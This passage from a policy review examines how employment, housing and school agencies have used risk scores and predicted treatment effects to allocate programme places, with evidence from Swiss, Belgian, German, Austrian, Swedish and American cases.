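| Mascolo and colleagues: months in work in the third year, permanent residents | 9.04 | 9.02 | not tested | 9.15 |
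| Mascolo and colleagues: the same, temporary residents | 7.99 | 7.99 | not tested | 8.08 |

In every setting studied, caseworkers did about as well as a lottery at assigning people to programmes. In the 2003 Swiss records, they sent people to job-search courses more often if they had good job prospects. Only 7% of the people the course was predicted to help took it, compared with 16% of everyone else. Incentives may explain some of this. Cockx and colleagues report that the Flemish service judged caseworkers by targets such as having 70% of participants in work within six months of the end of training. A caseworker can meet that target by choosing people who would have found work anyway.

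However, these comparisons can't detect a caseworker's skill in using information that is missing from the records. Suppose 100 people have identical records, a course would raise the chance of work by 10 points for half of them and do nothing for the rest, and a caseworker correctly picks the 50 who would benefit. The analyst sees that participants did 10 points better than similar non-participants, and wrongly concludes that the course helps everyone with these records by 10 points and that a lottery would have done just as well. The studies therefore show that caseworkers made little use of the recorded differences between people, but they don't show that caseworkers chose badly.

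### Lock-in

Many programmes reduce employment at first because people search less for work while they attend, which economists call lock-in. In Switzerland in 2003, participants in job-search courses were about 15 percentage points less likely to be in work during the first three months than similar non-participants, and the gap took 16 months to close. They lost 1.1 months of work over the first year and had not made up this loss after 31 months.

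Flemish vocational training had a similar cost at first but paid off later.

| | Largest fall in employment (percentage points) | Months until the effect turned positive | Later rise in employment (percentage points) | Net change in work over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational training | 8 | about 4 | 15 | +3.4 months |
| Longer vocational training | 18 | about 12 | 15 | +1.0 month |
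| Orientation training | 21 | 17 | 5 | −1.4 months |

Orientation training lasts only about a month, but 45% of participants enter another programme within three months of finishing, which probably explains the long lock-in. Most reassignment studies evaluate only the first programme a person enters. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates sequences of programmes.

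Lock-in does the least harm to people who had little chance of finding work. Suppose a course stops people looking for work for three months. Someone with a 20% monthly chance of finding a job loses a 49% chance of finding one by the end of the course, while someone with a 5% monthly chance loses only a 14% chance. So in the first months, a programme can appear to suit high-risk people better even if nobody learns anything from it.

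This seems to be most of what Knaus and colleagues found. Unskilled jobseekers lost about eight fewer days of work than others in the first six months, and foreigners also lost less. After six months, effects hardly differed between people. Choosing participants better would have cut the average loss from 0.82 months to 0.33, but running no course would have cut it to zero. The better conclusion is that the service should have offered far fewer places, since the course was predicted to help fewer than 1% of jobseekers.

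German welfare recipients experienced almost no lock-in, because the programmes were fairly short and few participants would have found work quickly without them. Over three years, all three programmes increased time in work by 35 to 45 days for men and 26 to 54 days for women.

### When poor prospects went with larger gains

In Flanders, the differences between people lasted beyond the lock-in period. Short vocational training added 5.8 months of work for people born abroad and 2.1 for people born in Belgium. Cockx and colleagues sorted jobseekers into eight groups by their estimated gains. Without training, the group that gained least would have worked 19 of the 30 months, and the group that gained most would have worked 13.

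Spinnewijn and co-authors found the opposite for job search counselling in the same employment service, with the effect falling sharply as risk rose. Both results can be true. Training may give newcomers skills or local experience that employers want, while counselling may mostly speed up a search that was already likely to succeed. Training also takes up months of search time, and people with good prospects lose more from that. The comparison is uncertain, however, because the training study relies on unconfoundedness. Cockx and colleagues left intensive counselling out of their analysis because a check suggested that participants differed from non-participants in unrecorded ways.

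Even so, giving priority to people with the most past unemployment achieved only about a third of the best rule's gain in employment among the people reassigned. The group that gained most consisted largely of recent migrants, who had averaged less than two months of registered unemployment in the previous ten years because they had not been in Belgium long. Past unemployment was therefore a poor measure of their risk, and ranking by it gave low priority to people whom a score predicting future employment would have placed near the top.

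In all three studies that tested it, putting people with poor prospects first did slightly better than a lottery. It achieved about 38% of the best possible gain over a lottery in the 2003 Swiss records and 11% in Germany. These shares may be too low, since the best possible gain is probably overestimated.

### How much reassignment could add

Cockx and colleagues report that reassignment could raise time in work by up to 20% for the people it moves into, out of or between programmes, who are roughly a tenth of all jobseekers. Across all jobseekers, average time in work rises from 16.1 to 16.4 months, or by about nine days. But only 6% of jobseekers had a place, so the gain is about five months of work per place, which is large for a change that needs no extra places.

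A policy tree with three levels of questions captured about 70% of the combined gain from more employment and less unemployment. It assigns no training to people aged 28 or under. Among older people, it assigns vocational training to those born in eastern EU countries and orientation training to those born elsewhere who speak no Dutch. Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that using country of birth and language might be illegal or politically unacceptable.

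In Germany, the best assignment added seven days of work per person over three years, or 14% for the people it moved. Assigning people with a four-level decision tree added three days. The tree gave places in the most effective programme, private placement, only to women, and strongly favoured people in western Germany and in places with good labour markets. Goller and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between east and west. Women gained more from the programmes in places where unemployment was low, so a service that followed these estimates would move help away from regions where jobs are hardest to find.

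The 2025 Swiss study is less encouraging. With each programme's share of people capped at its existing level, a three-level tree raised employment in the third year by less than a day for permanent residents, and slightly reduced it for temporary residents. Adding more characteristics or levels barely helped. However, the three-level tree left 67% of permanent residents without a programme, compared with 43% under the caseworkers, and their employment was no lower. It assigned none of them to basic courses, such as job application training, which on average reduced employment. This suggests that the service could have saved money by closing many of the existing places.

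Changing the mix of programmes had a larger effect. Doubling the share of permanent residents on wage subsidies raised their employment by 0.2 months in the third year, and giving everyone a subsidy raised it by about 0.5. Bearth and colleagues write that these results strengthen the case for shallow policy trees. That seems right only if the service can expand the subsidy, and in that case the gain comes mainly from the subsidy itself, since the unrestricted tree gave it to everyone.

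A service could also keep everyone's programme the same and change which caseworker they see. *Who With Whom?* (2025) proposes a method for learning good matches from past records and estimates that it could raise the job-finding rate by about 1 percentage point at almost no cost. Some expensive counselling programmes have a similar effect. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes good and bad matches differ by a reasonable amount, so the real gain depends on whether they do.

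### Homelessness services

Kube, Das and Fowler (2019), in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, applied the same idea to homelessness services in an American metropolitan area. They used administrative records to predict each household's chance of returning to the homelessness system under each type of service. They then reassigned households among the existing places to minimise the expected number of returns.

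Their model predicted fewer returns to homelessness overall, but a substantial share of households had a higher predicted chance of returning than under the original assignment. The number of places was fixed, so some households lost a service that suited them to others who would gain more. The same researchers reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 article, *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*. Under such a rule, a household likely to become homeless again whatever help it gets can lose its place, just as a jobseeker whom counselling barely helps can, but the household may end up on the street as a result.

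### Why the real gains would probably be smaller

#### Choosing and judging with the same estimates

The Belgian and German studies use the same predictions to choose the best assignment and to calculate its results, so their totals include an overestimate that testing on held-out people would remove.

In the German data, the predicted effects of job-search training among women had a standard deviation of 15 days, while a typical prediction had a standard error of 16. Some of that error shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount and so doesn't affect the ranking, but much of the apparent variation between people could still be noise.

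The problem is more visible in the Belgian four-level tree. For some people, assignment to longer vocational training depends on whether they became unemployed in December 2014, which was simply the first month in the data. Mascolo and colleagues tested their rules on people whose data they had not used to build the rules, which may be one reason they found such small gains.

#### Unrecorded motivation

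Researchers can partly check for unrecorded differences by estimating a programme's "effect" on employment before it began. The true effect is zero, so a large estimate means that participants already differed from non-participants with similar records. Goller and colleagues ran this placebo test on a fourth programme, a short internship in a firm. In an earlier year, men who later took an internship had worked 15 days more than comparable men, and women 9 days more than comparable women. Firms help choose their interns and probably notice things that the records leave out, so Goller and colleagues dropped the programme from their main analysis. For the other three programmes, the estimates were within about two days of zero.

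The Belgian programmes passed a similar but less demanding test, with only 285 to 360 participants per programme. For longer vocational training, the estimate was half a month over nine months, with a standard error of 0.3. A bias of that size would be serious for a programme with an estimated benefit of one month over 30 months. The test also covered only people with an earlier spell of unemployment in Flanders, so it left out many of the recent migrants who seemed to gain most.

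#### Places, costs and timing

Without a limit on places, the Belgian rule would send 97% of jobseekers to short vocational training, which only 2% actually took. Fixing the number of places is more realistic, but an office still can't compare everyone before deciding, because people register week by week. A place given to someone in March is no longer free for a better candidate in April. Places are also local, and Knaus and colleagues acknowledge that their rules ignore the capacity of regional training centres. Neither the Belgian nor the German study had data on what each programme cost, so we can't tell from them whether more places would be worth the money.

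The choice of period can also change which programme looks best. Mascolo and colleagues judged their rules by employment in the third year, when most lock-in is over. Wage subsidies added 0.74 months of work in that year for permanent residents. Over all three years, they added only 0.27 months and reduced participants' total earnings by 3,871 francs. A service that counted the whole period would have less reason to expand the subsidies. But stopping the count after three years understates the benefits of long courses if they continue beyond that point.

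#### Displacement

A participant may also take a job that another jobseeker would have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured this in France with two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible young, educated jobseekers who would be offered job placement help in each of 235 local labour markets: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. The second determined who got the offer. The researchers could then compare jobseekers who were not offered help in areas with the programme to jobseekers in areas without it.

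After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than people who were not. But the gains were temporary, and some of the jobs would otherwise have gone to eligible people who got no offer, especially where the labour market was weak. The programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

A study that compares only participants and non-participants counts displacement as a benefit of the programme. Suppose that 50 of every 100 jobseekers would find work without the programme. The programme helps 100 people, and 55 of them find work. But three of the five extra jobs would otherwise have gone to a group of 100 non-participants, so only 47 people in that group find work. The comparison shows a gain of 8 jobs, although the programme added only 2.

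The reassignment studies assume that displacement is negligible because the programmes are small relative to the labour force. This is fairly plausible for swaps among the 6% of Flemish jobseekers who had programme places, but less so for a large expansion of Swiss wage subsidies, which already reached a quarter of the unemployed. Mascolo and colleagues recommend expanding the subsidies gradually to avoid distorting the market. In Germany, displacement might even strengthen the case for the policy tree, because the tree sends help to places with good labour markets, where participants in the French trial took fewer jobs from others.

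## What happened when employment and housing services used the scores

Simulated reassignment assumes that caseworkers will act on the estimates. Switzerland tested this in 2005 with a system that predicted how each jobseeker would do in each programme and suggested the best one. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, found that caseworkers who could see the suggestions chose much the same programmes as those who couldn't.

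### How the Swiss system chose a programme

The researchers built the system from records of 460,442 people aged 25 to 55 who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. The records covered education, languages, past programmes, caseworkers' ratings of employability and about eleven years of monthly earnings. The system offered six to eight options, including waiting, depending on the region. For each option, it predicted how many months of stable work a person would have in the next year, counting only jobs that lasted at least three months. It updated the predictions every two weeks because the best choice can change as someone stays out of work longer.

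Behncke and colleagues give this example of what a caseworker might see for one jobseeker.

| Option | Predicted months of stable work in the next 12 |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in own occupation | 5.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search or personality course | 2.7 |

The differences between the rows are estimated treatment effects. A job-search course, for instance, would give this person 4 fewer months of stable work than waiting.

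The screen also showed how certain the ranking was. The best options appeared in green and the worst in red, with enough options in green to include the truly best one with high statistical confidence. In the example, waiting and the computer course were both green because the 0.6-month gap between them was too small to tell which was better. The number of green options ranged from one to all of them, depending on the jobseeker. The researchers asked caseworkers to pick a green option, with a slight preference for the one with the highest prediction.

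### The trial and its result

The trial ran in 21 employment offices in five regions. Within each office, a lottery gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the system. In total, the 146 caseworkers with access were responsible for 18,713 jobseekers, and the 137 without it were responsible for 16,677. Randomising jobseekers instead of caseworkers would have given each caseworker suggestions for some clients and not for others, and caseworkers might have applied what they learned from the first group to the second.

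Caseworkers with access got a one-hour introduction and could then look up any of their clients online. They kept full discretion over programmes. The researchers also calculated suggestions for the comparison group's clients but hid them, to measure how often caseworkers picked the suggested option without seeing it. The results exclude Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the system and the two groups of jobseekers were not comparable.

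| What the jobseeker got | Caseworker had access | Caseworker had no access |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the highest prediction, within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Any green option, within 90 days | 29% | 29% |
| The option with the highest prediction, among people who entered a programme by the end of 2006 | 27% | 26% |
| Any green option by the end of 2006, if waiting always counts as green | 75% | 74% |

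The last two rows allow for caseworkers who decided for themselves whether someone needed a programme and consulted the system only about which one to offer. Allowing for this makes no real difference to the result.

The trial was large enough that a modest change, such as a rise from 12% to 15%, would probably have been visible. Clients of the same caseworker tend to get similar programmes, so the 31,000 jobseekers provide less information than 31,000 unrelated ones would. But even if the correlation between such clients were 0.05, the difference in the first row would have a standard error of only about 1 percentage point.

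Caseworkers never opened the predictions for 63% of the jobseekers they could have looked up. Of the 142 caseworkers with access who had any clients, 21 never opened the system, and use declined during the trial. Low use explains only part of the result, because looking at the predictions doesn't seem to have changed decisions. Behncke and colleagues estimated the effect of looking, using the lottery to correct for caseworkers' choices about which clients to look up. The effect was zero for people already registered when the trial began, and slightly negative but not statistically significant for people who registered later.

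The trial had also excluded caseworkers who said beforehand that they didn't want to take part, so those who ignored the system were, if anything, more willing to participate than those who were excluded.

### What the trial leaves open about the predictions

The trial can't show whether following the suggestions would have helped anyone, because hardly any jobseekers got a different programme as a result of the predictions. Unsurprisingly, the researchers found no clear effect on employment. Comparing jobseekers who got the suggested option with those who didn't would not answer the question either, since caseworkers had their own reasons for each choice.

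Caseworkers often disagreed with the system, so prior agreement doesn't explain the identical rates in the two groups. In the Bern region, the system ranked an active programme first for about 90% of jobseekers, but caseworkers sent only 35% to one. In Zürich, it ranked a language course first for 32% of jobseekers, but only 5% got one as their first programme.

These figures suggest that caseworkers may not have followed the system's recommendations because there were too few places, whatever they thought of the system. It considered each jobseeker separately and ignored both cost and the number of places available. If caseworkers in Bern had followed its first choices, the region would have needed roughly two and a half times as many places. The trial is good evidence about whether advice changes caseworkers' behaviour, but it did not test effect-based targeting with a fixed number of places,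 which is what most agencies have.

### Why caseworkers ignored the suggestions

Behncke and colleagues offer two explanations. Caseworkers may have trusted their own judgement more than a statistical estimate, or they may have feared that a successful trial would lead to a national system that took decisions away from them.

Caseworkers may misjudge how much a programme will help a client, because each one sees a limited number of clients and often loses track of them once they leave the register. Someone who becomes unemployed again may see a different caseworker or register at another office, so the first caseworker never learns that the job didn't last. A national database contains these later spells of unemployment. But caseworkers can observe a client's motivation and personality, which the database records badly or not at all.

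They may also have wanted a different outcome from the one the system predicted. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers about their main goal for low-skilled clients, around 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% chose lasting reintegration and 25% chose rapid reintegration. Swiss law puts most weight on rapid reintegration and none on personal wellbeing. A caseworker who sends an isolated client to a course to meet people will not change that decision because the system predicts that the course delays work. Liu and colleagues note more generally that staff who disagree with a decision tool's goals may ignore it.

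Behncke and colleagues recommend paying caseworkers to follow the suggestions during future trials. This would help to show whether the predictions are any good, but it would also discourage caseworkers from making justified exceptions. They also mention a Michigan pilot that compared targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random ones. An evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost. This result is more favourable to statistical assignment than the Swiss one, and it comes from a trial in which the two groups' assignments actually differed.

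### Earlier tools in Canada and Georgia

Canada had begun to build a similar system, the Service and Outcome Measurement System (SOMS), in 1994. *Targeting Reemployment Services in Canada* (Colpitts and Smith, 2002) describes how it combined 19 sets of administrative records covering more than 10 million people. A counsellor could open a client's file and press a button labelled "What Works Best Solution" to compare about 25 services by their predicted effect on earnings, weeks of work, the chance of a job or savings in benefits. The system estimated each effect by adding one more service to the client's record and recalculating the predicted outcome.

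Early versions often recommended the same service to most clients, in some cases 70% of them, and the recommended service tended to differ depending on the outcome considered. Recommending one service to most clients isn't necessarily an error, because it may be the best one for them. Revised versions distinguished better between clients, but their margins of error were too wide to show which service was best. The developers narrowed the margins considerably in early 2000.

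The developers could not construct a comparison group from the data because people who had used the employment service were too different from people who never had, a problem known as lack of overlap. Programmes had also become more varied as provinces took them over and adapted them to local conditions, so an average effect estimated from old records was a poor guide to the effect of a particular office's programme.

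Staff resistance was at least as damaging. The department showed counsellors the prototype while it was preparing to cut 5,000 jobs, and in focus groups about a third of them feared that the system would replace them. Another 5% or so objected to the system on principle. Critics called the underlying records a "Big Brother" database. The department deleted the database in 2002, before trying the system in the field.

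Georgia's Frontline Decision Support System got slightly further. Staff at two career centres tested it in the early 2000s, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Frontline Decision Support System FDSS Prototype Deployed*. One part estimated a client's chance of re-employment and likely earnings and listed related occupations. The other suggested the services after which similar people had most often found jobs, without estimating the services' effects.

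Georgia was installing new computers when a recession brought a surge of benefit claims, and staff worked nights and weekends to register the claimants. New senior managers then took over with other priorities. Nobody evaluated the system's effect. As in the Canadian case, the tool failed for reasons unrelated to its predictions, so Georgia's experience provides almost no evidence on whether the predictions were useful.

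### Austria's three groups

Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a risk score to sort jobseekers into three groups. People in the top group had at least a 66% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months. Those in the bottom group had less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years, and everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate training and other expensive programmes on the middle group. It expected the top group to manage mostly on their own and intended to send the bottom group to cheaper counselling by outside organisations.

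This arrangement used a risk score but didn't put the people at highest risk first. It relied on the assumption that expensive help benefits people with middling prospects most, as in the inverted U, but the score didn't estimate any programme's effect.

The system became controversial because of the characteristics it used. In a sample formula that Holl and co-authors published in 2018, being a woman lowered the predicted odds of finding work by about 13%, and caring duties, which counted only for women, lowered them by a further 14%. These reductions could move a woman just above the upper threshold into the middle group, where she would qualify for more support, but could move a woman just above the lower threshold out of that group, where she would qualify for less.

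Liu and colleagues note concerns about gender and citizenship bias, citing a 2025 audit by Achterhold and co-authors. The audit, which covered only records of young jobseekers in Vienna, found that the model would put more than 30% of them in the wrong group. The model also tended to wrongly place women in the group with high chances of finding work, which had low priority for support.

#### The court case

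The Austrian data protection authority ruled against the system in August 2020, before the AMS had introduced it nationally. It argued, among other things, that some decisions might rest on the score alone. The EU's GDPR restricts decisions that computers make about people without real human involvement. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, finding that advisers would decide on a plan only after talking to the jobseeker.

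The higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment in December 2023 and ordered a new review. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found no breach of the GDPR and confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete the system's data before the ruling, and the project is over for good.

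### Sweden's "too near" and "too far"

Sweden's employment service still uses a risk score to decide who can join Rusta och matcha ("Prepare and Match"), in which jobseekers choose a provider of training or guidance. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines how the tool works and how the service explains its decisions. A neural network, trained on 1.1 million past profiles, estimates the chance that a person will find work within six months. It uses 26 characteristics, including age, gender and education, along with data on the area where the person lives.

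The tool combines this estimate with the length of the person's current unemployment and classes them as too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market. The service regards the first group as needing little help and the last as needing more than the programme offers. It sets the thresholds to select those most likely to find a job through the programme while keeping enrolment within budget. The service therefore aims to select people by the programme's effect on them, but the model predicts only who will find work, and the thresholds reflect a guess about who will benefit.

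Caseworkers have much less freedom than those in the Swiss trial. The service tells them to follow the recommendation in most cases, and they must contact a special working group if they want to overrule a refusal. Some caseworkers told interviewers that they were reluctant to try because the group rarely allowed exceptions.

#### What jobseekers learn

The service's letters list four factors that contributed to a decision, such as age or city of residence, but not how each one affected it. Length of unemployment always comes first, whether or not it mattered most. A program ranks the others by fitting a simple model that approximates the neural network for people similar to the jobseeker, and such approximations can be unreliable.

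The letter's explanation can mislead even when the factor it lists did affect the estimate. Suppose a 50-year-old has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work, which the tool classifies as too near to the job market. If age had lowered the estimate a lot, the letter could list age as a reason for the refusal, even though it had made that refusal less likely. The letter would also omit the thresholds, so someone refused because the service had tightened them to save money could not find this out.

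*Too Far Away from the Job Market* contrasts this with a letter from another Swedish agency reducing a person's disability compensation. The agency cited the 24 hours a week the person had been working and explained that working more than half-time for over three months showed an improved ability to work. The recipient could dispute the hours or the conclusion, while a jobseeker who learns only that "age" contributed has nothing comparable to dispute.

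#### The data protection review

On 5 November 2026, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, announced a review of the tool after media reports and tips from the public. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists five questions: whether the tool is lawful, whether it is necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether jobseekers know how the service uses their data. Kollega also summarises reports in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the tool is inaccurate, that caseworkers don't understand it, that lawyers at the service resigned in protest, and that jobseekers are not told about the profiling.

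The last allegation seems to conflict with the letters, which mention a comparison with statistics. But the service sends written reasons for a refusal only on request, so many of the people it turned away may never have seen such a letter.

IMY scheduled an inspection for 24 November, at which staff would demonstrate the system. Interviews with caseworkers were then meant to establish whether people or the algorithm really make the decisions, according to Wallenrud (2026) in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*. IMY can require changes if it finds shortcomings. An earlier case suggests the consequences could be serious. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that, after IMY intervened, Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations.

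Like that fraud model, France's new tool selects people for checks rather than support. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) describes a score that the French employment service has tested on 7,000 files to choose which jobseekers to check first. The tool does not itself impose penalties. Being selected is still a burden for the jobseeker, so evidence about who benefits from counselling is irrelevant to whether the tool is justified.

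### A vulnerability score for housing

American homelessness services have relied on a simpler risk score, the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Staff ask a person about matters including health, drug use, history of homelessness and emergency room visits, then add up points for the answers. In the version for single adults, a score of 8 or more out of 17 indicated permanent housing with support services, 4 to 7 indicated shorter-term rental help, and 3 or less indicated no housing programme.

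These cut-offs used a measure of vulnerability to recommend treatment, without evidence that people with 8 points gained more from permanent housing than people with 7. The score was also a poor measure of vulnerability. Brown and co-authors reported in 2018 that the same person could get quite different scores on different occasions, and that the type of housing people got significantly predicted who would return to homelessness services, but the score did not. A 2019 analysis by the consultancy C4 Innovations found that white people tended to score higher than people of colour, which gave them better access to permanent housing.

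People also had to disclose addiction, illness or abuse to a stranger to get a high score. Those with the most reason to distrust officials could therefore appear less vulnerable than they were. OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the tool, announced in late 2020 that it would phase the tool out, although some communities kept using it.

Organisations that stop using a score still have to choose whom to help. Without a predictive model, they usually give priority to broad categories of people, according to research by Johnson and Zhang that Liu and colleagues cite. In the housing voucher programmes that Johnson and Zhang studied, these categories reflected a mixture of health needs, local ties and old ideas about who deserves help. A category such as "local resident" is easier to understand than the VI-SPDAT, but belonging to it isn't evidence that someone needs help or would benefit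 from it.

### Discretion

The amount of discretion staff had is a better explanation than the kind of score for how much the scores affected who got help. American profiling and the Swedish tool made a risk score nearly binding, so it determined who got help. Caseworkers in the Swiss trial were free to decide for themselves, and they ignored the estimates of effects. Flemish counsellors were also largely free, and their risk score decided few counselling places. These cases therefore don't show that caseworkers accept risk scores and reject estimates of effects.

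Discretion also matters legally. The Austrian court accepted the AMS system because advisers kept full authority, and IMY is asking whether Swedish caseworkers have any discretion in practice. In the EU, the discretion that makes a tool lawful may also let staff ignore it. But EU law also permits automated decisions if national law authorises them and protects the people affected. An office could also let caseworkers depart from a recommendation without permission, as long as they write down a reason. The office could then still use what caseworkers know about a client, and it would have a record of where they think the model goes wrong.

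### Explaining and contesting a refusal

A risk score can be fairly easy to explain if the model is simple. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five characteristics. Someone who was not confident of finding a job got a predicted 83% risk of remaining unemployed, whatever their other characteristics. A caseworker could tell a jobseeker which answer had produced the result, which no one can do with the Swedish neural network.

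An office explaining an effect-based decision has to describe two predictions and the difference between them. In the example with four kinds of jobseeker, it would have to tell people with serious health problems that they have a 10% chance of finding work, that counselling would raise it to 12%, and that the place is going to someone with better prospects. This is harder to hear than "you need less help than others", and probably harder to believe. A policy tree would make the rule easy to state, but the rule could still be hard to defend. Few jobseekers would accept that their course depended on the month they lost their job, as it did for some people in the Belgian tree.

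Showing how uncertain the estimates are could make such decisions more acceptable. When the Swiss system marked several options in green, caseworkers had a reason to ask clients which one they preferred. The Swedish tool gives a single recommendation, which is the same for a jobseeker just beyond the threshold as for one far beyond it.

Under either kind of score, a person can challenge incorrect records, such as a missing qualification. Predictions are harder to challenge, especially estimates of treatment effects. A jobseeker whom the Swedish service refused as too near to the job market can cite still being unemployed a year later as evidence against the score. One such case doesn't prove the score wrong, since one in five people with an 80% chance of finding work will not find it, but many such cases would show that the score was too optimistic. A jobseeker refused because counselling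 would supposedly add only 2 points to their chance of finding work has no such evidence, because nobody will ever see how they would have done with counselling. An appeal body would need trial results for similar people, and if the agency has never run a trial, neither side can show whether the estimate is right.

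## Individual scores compared with more places or help for whole groups

Risk-based and effect-based targeting both require an agency to score individuals. Scoring costs money that could pay for more places. An agency could also help everyone in the schools or neighbourhoods that are doing worst, rather than choosing between individuals.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran an early warning system from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled pupils high, moderate or low risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; published in 2025) followed about 215,000 pupils who got a score in eighth grade, at about age 13.

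The predictions were fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk. But the scores ranked pupils of different races unfairly. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had predicted chances of graduating on time of around 35% and other pupils around 60%, so a school that started with the lowest predictions would have helped the white pupils first.

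To estimate the system's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cut-offs between labels. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be compared, and a reliable test for an effect of that size would need about four times as many.

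If the true effect was small, the most likely reason is that the label did not come with any help. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils, but Liu and colleagues report that it gave schools no firm guidance on what to do and did not systematically record what they did. Lack of use is a weaker explanation, because the estimates cover only districts that logged on at least once a year. The comparison can't show what happened to pupils far below the cut-off, who may have got the most help.

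### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils. One calculated individual scores from everything in the records, and the other used only facts about the pupil's school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local incomes. Among 40,000 other pupils, the 11% with the lowest individual scores had an on-time graduation rate of 61%, compared with 68% for the 11% with the lowest school-based scores.

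They argue that this gap doesn't matter for targeting. If help adds 5 percentage points to the graduation chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it adds 5 points in both groups. School-based scores work well in Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

The argument depends on help having the same effect on everyone. The table shows how many extra pupils would graduate per 1,000 helped in each of the two groups, under three simple assumptions about the effect of help.

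| What help does | Lowest individual scores | Lowest school-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to everyone's chance | 50 | 50 |
| Prevents a fifth of failures | 78 | 64 |
| Raises each pupil's chance by a tenth of its value | 61 | 68 |

Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that effects differed between the subgroups they checked. This is only weak evidence that the effects were similar, since they could not distinguish even the average effect from zero. They also suggest that pupils chosen according to their school might respond better, because they attended more often and had higher test scores, which would resemble the last row.

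School-based targeting misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating but were not in the group that school-based targeting selected. But targeting schools allows help that nobody can give to one pupil at a time, such as better facilities. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data therefore give the state a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

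### Ten more places or a better score

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, published in 2024, compares better prediction with more places when effects vary between people. The agency ranks people by predicted effect, and the model rests on the same normal curves as the earlier formula for the average effect among those chosen. If the average effect μ is positive and fewer than half of a pool of N people get a place, then

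total gain = N × [qμ + ρσφ(z)],

where q, ρ and σ are again the share given a place, the score's correlation with true effects and the standard deviation of those effects. The cut-off z is in standard deviations above the average score, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there.

An extra place goes to the next person on the list, who gains μ + ρσz on average. A better score instead improves the choice of people for all the existing places. For small changes, more places therefore do more good if

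extra places × (μ + ρσz) > N × σφ(z) × increase in ρ.

Suppose an office has 1,000 jobseekers, and a programme would raise their chances of employment by an average of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4. The office can either add ten places to the programme or raise the score's correlation with true effects from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Places now | Jobs added by ten more places | Jobs added by the better score |
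|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The extra places bring more benefit than the better score if the programme has 50 places, but less if it has 300, because the better score then improves the use of six times as many places. The two options are about equal at 90 places.

The result also depends on the average effect. If it were 1 point instead of 5, the better score would add more jobs even with 50 places, 0.4 compared with 0.3. More places are most valuable when nearly anyone who gets one will benefit, and Perdomo limits the conclusions to programmes of that kind. The conclusions are therefore doubtful for courses that keep many participants out of work for months.

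Perdomo also assumes the agency has so much data that it can improve the score only by recording new characteristics. This is realistic for predicting outcomes, since Wisconsin had records on over 300,000 pupils, but not for most estimates of treatment effects, which are noisy because few agencies have large trials.

### Reaching more of the worst-off

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, measures success by the share of the worst-off whom an office reaches, regardless of what the help does for them. Their model of German unemployment explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. An office using the model to choose 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of those who went on to long-term unemployment, and one choosing 25% would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of them, an office would have to choose about 40% of jobseekers.

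Under fairly common conditions, increasing capacity by one percentage point provably finds more of the worst-off than increasing the variation a score explains by one percentage point. The score must already explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, and the office must have no more places than people it wants to find. Better prediction matters most when a score explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for the people the office wants to find.

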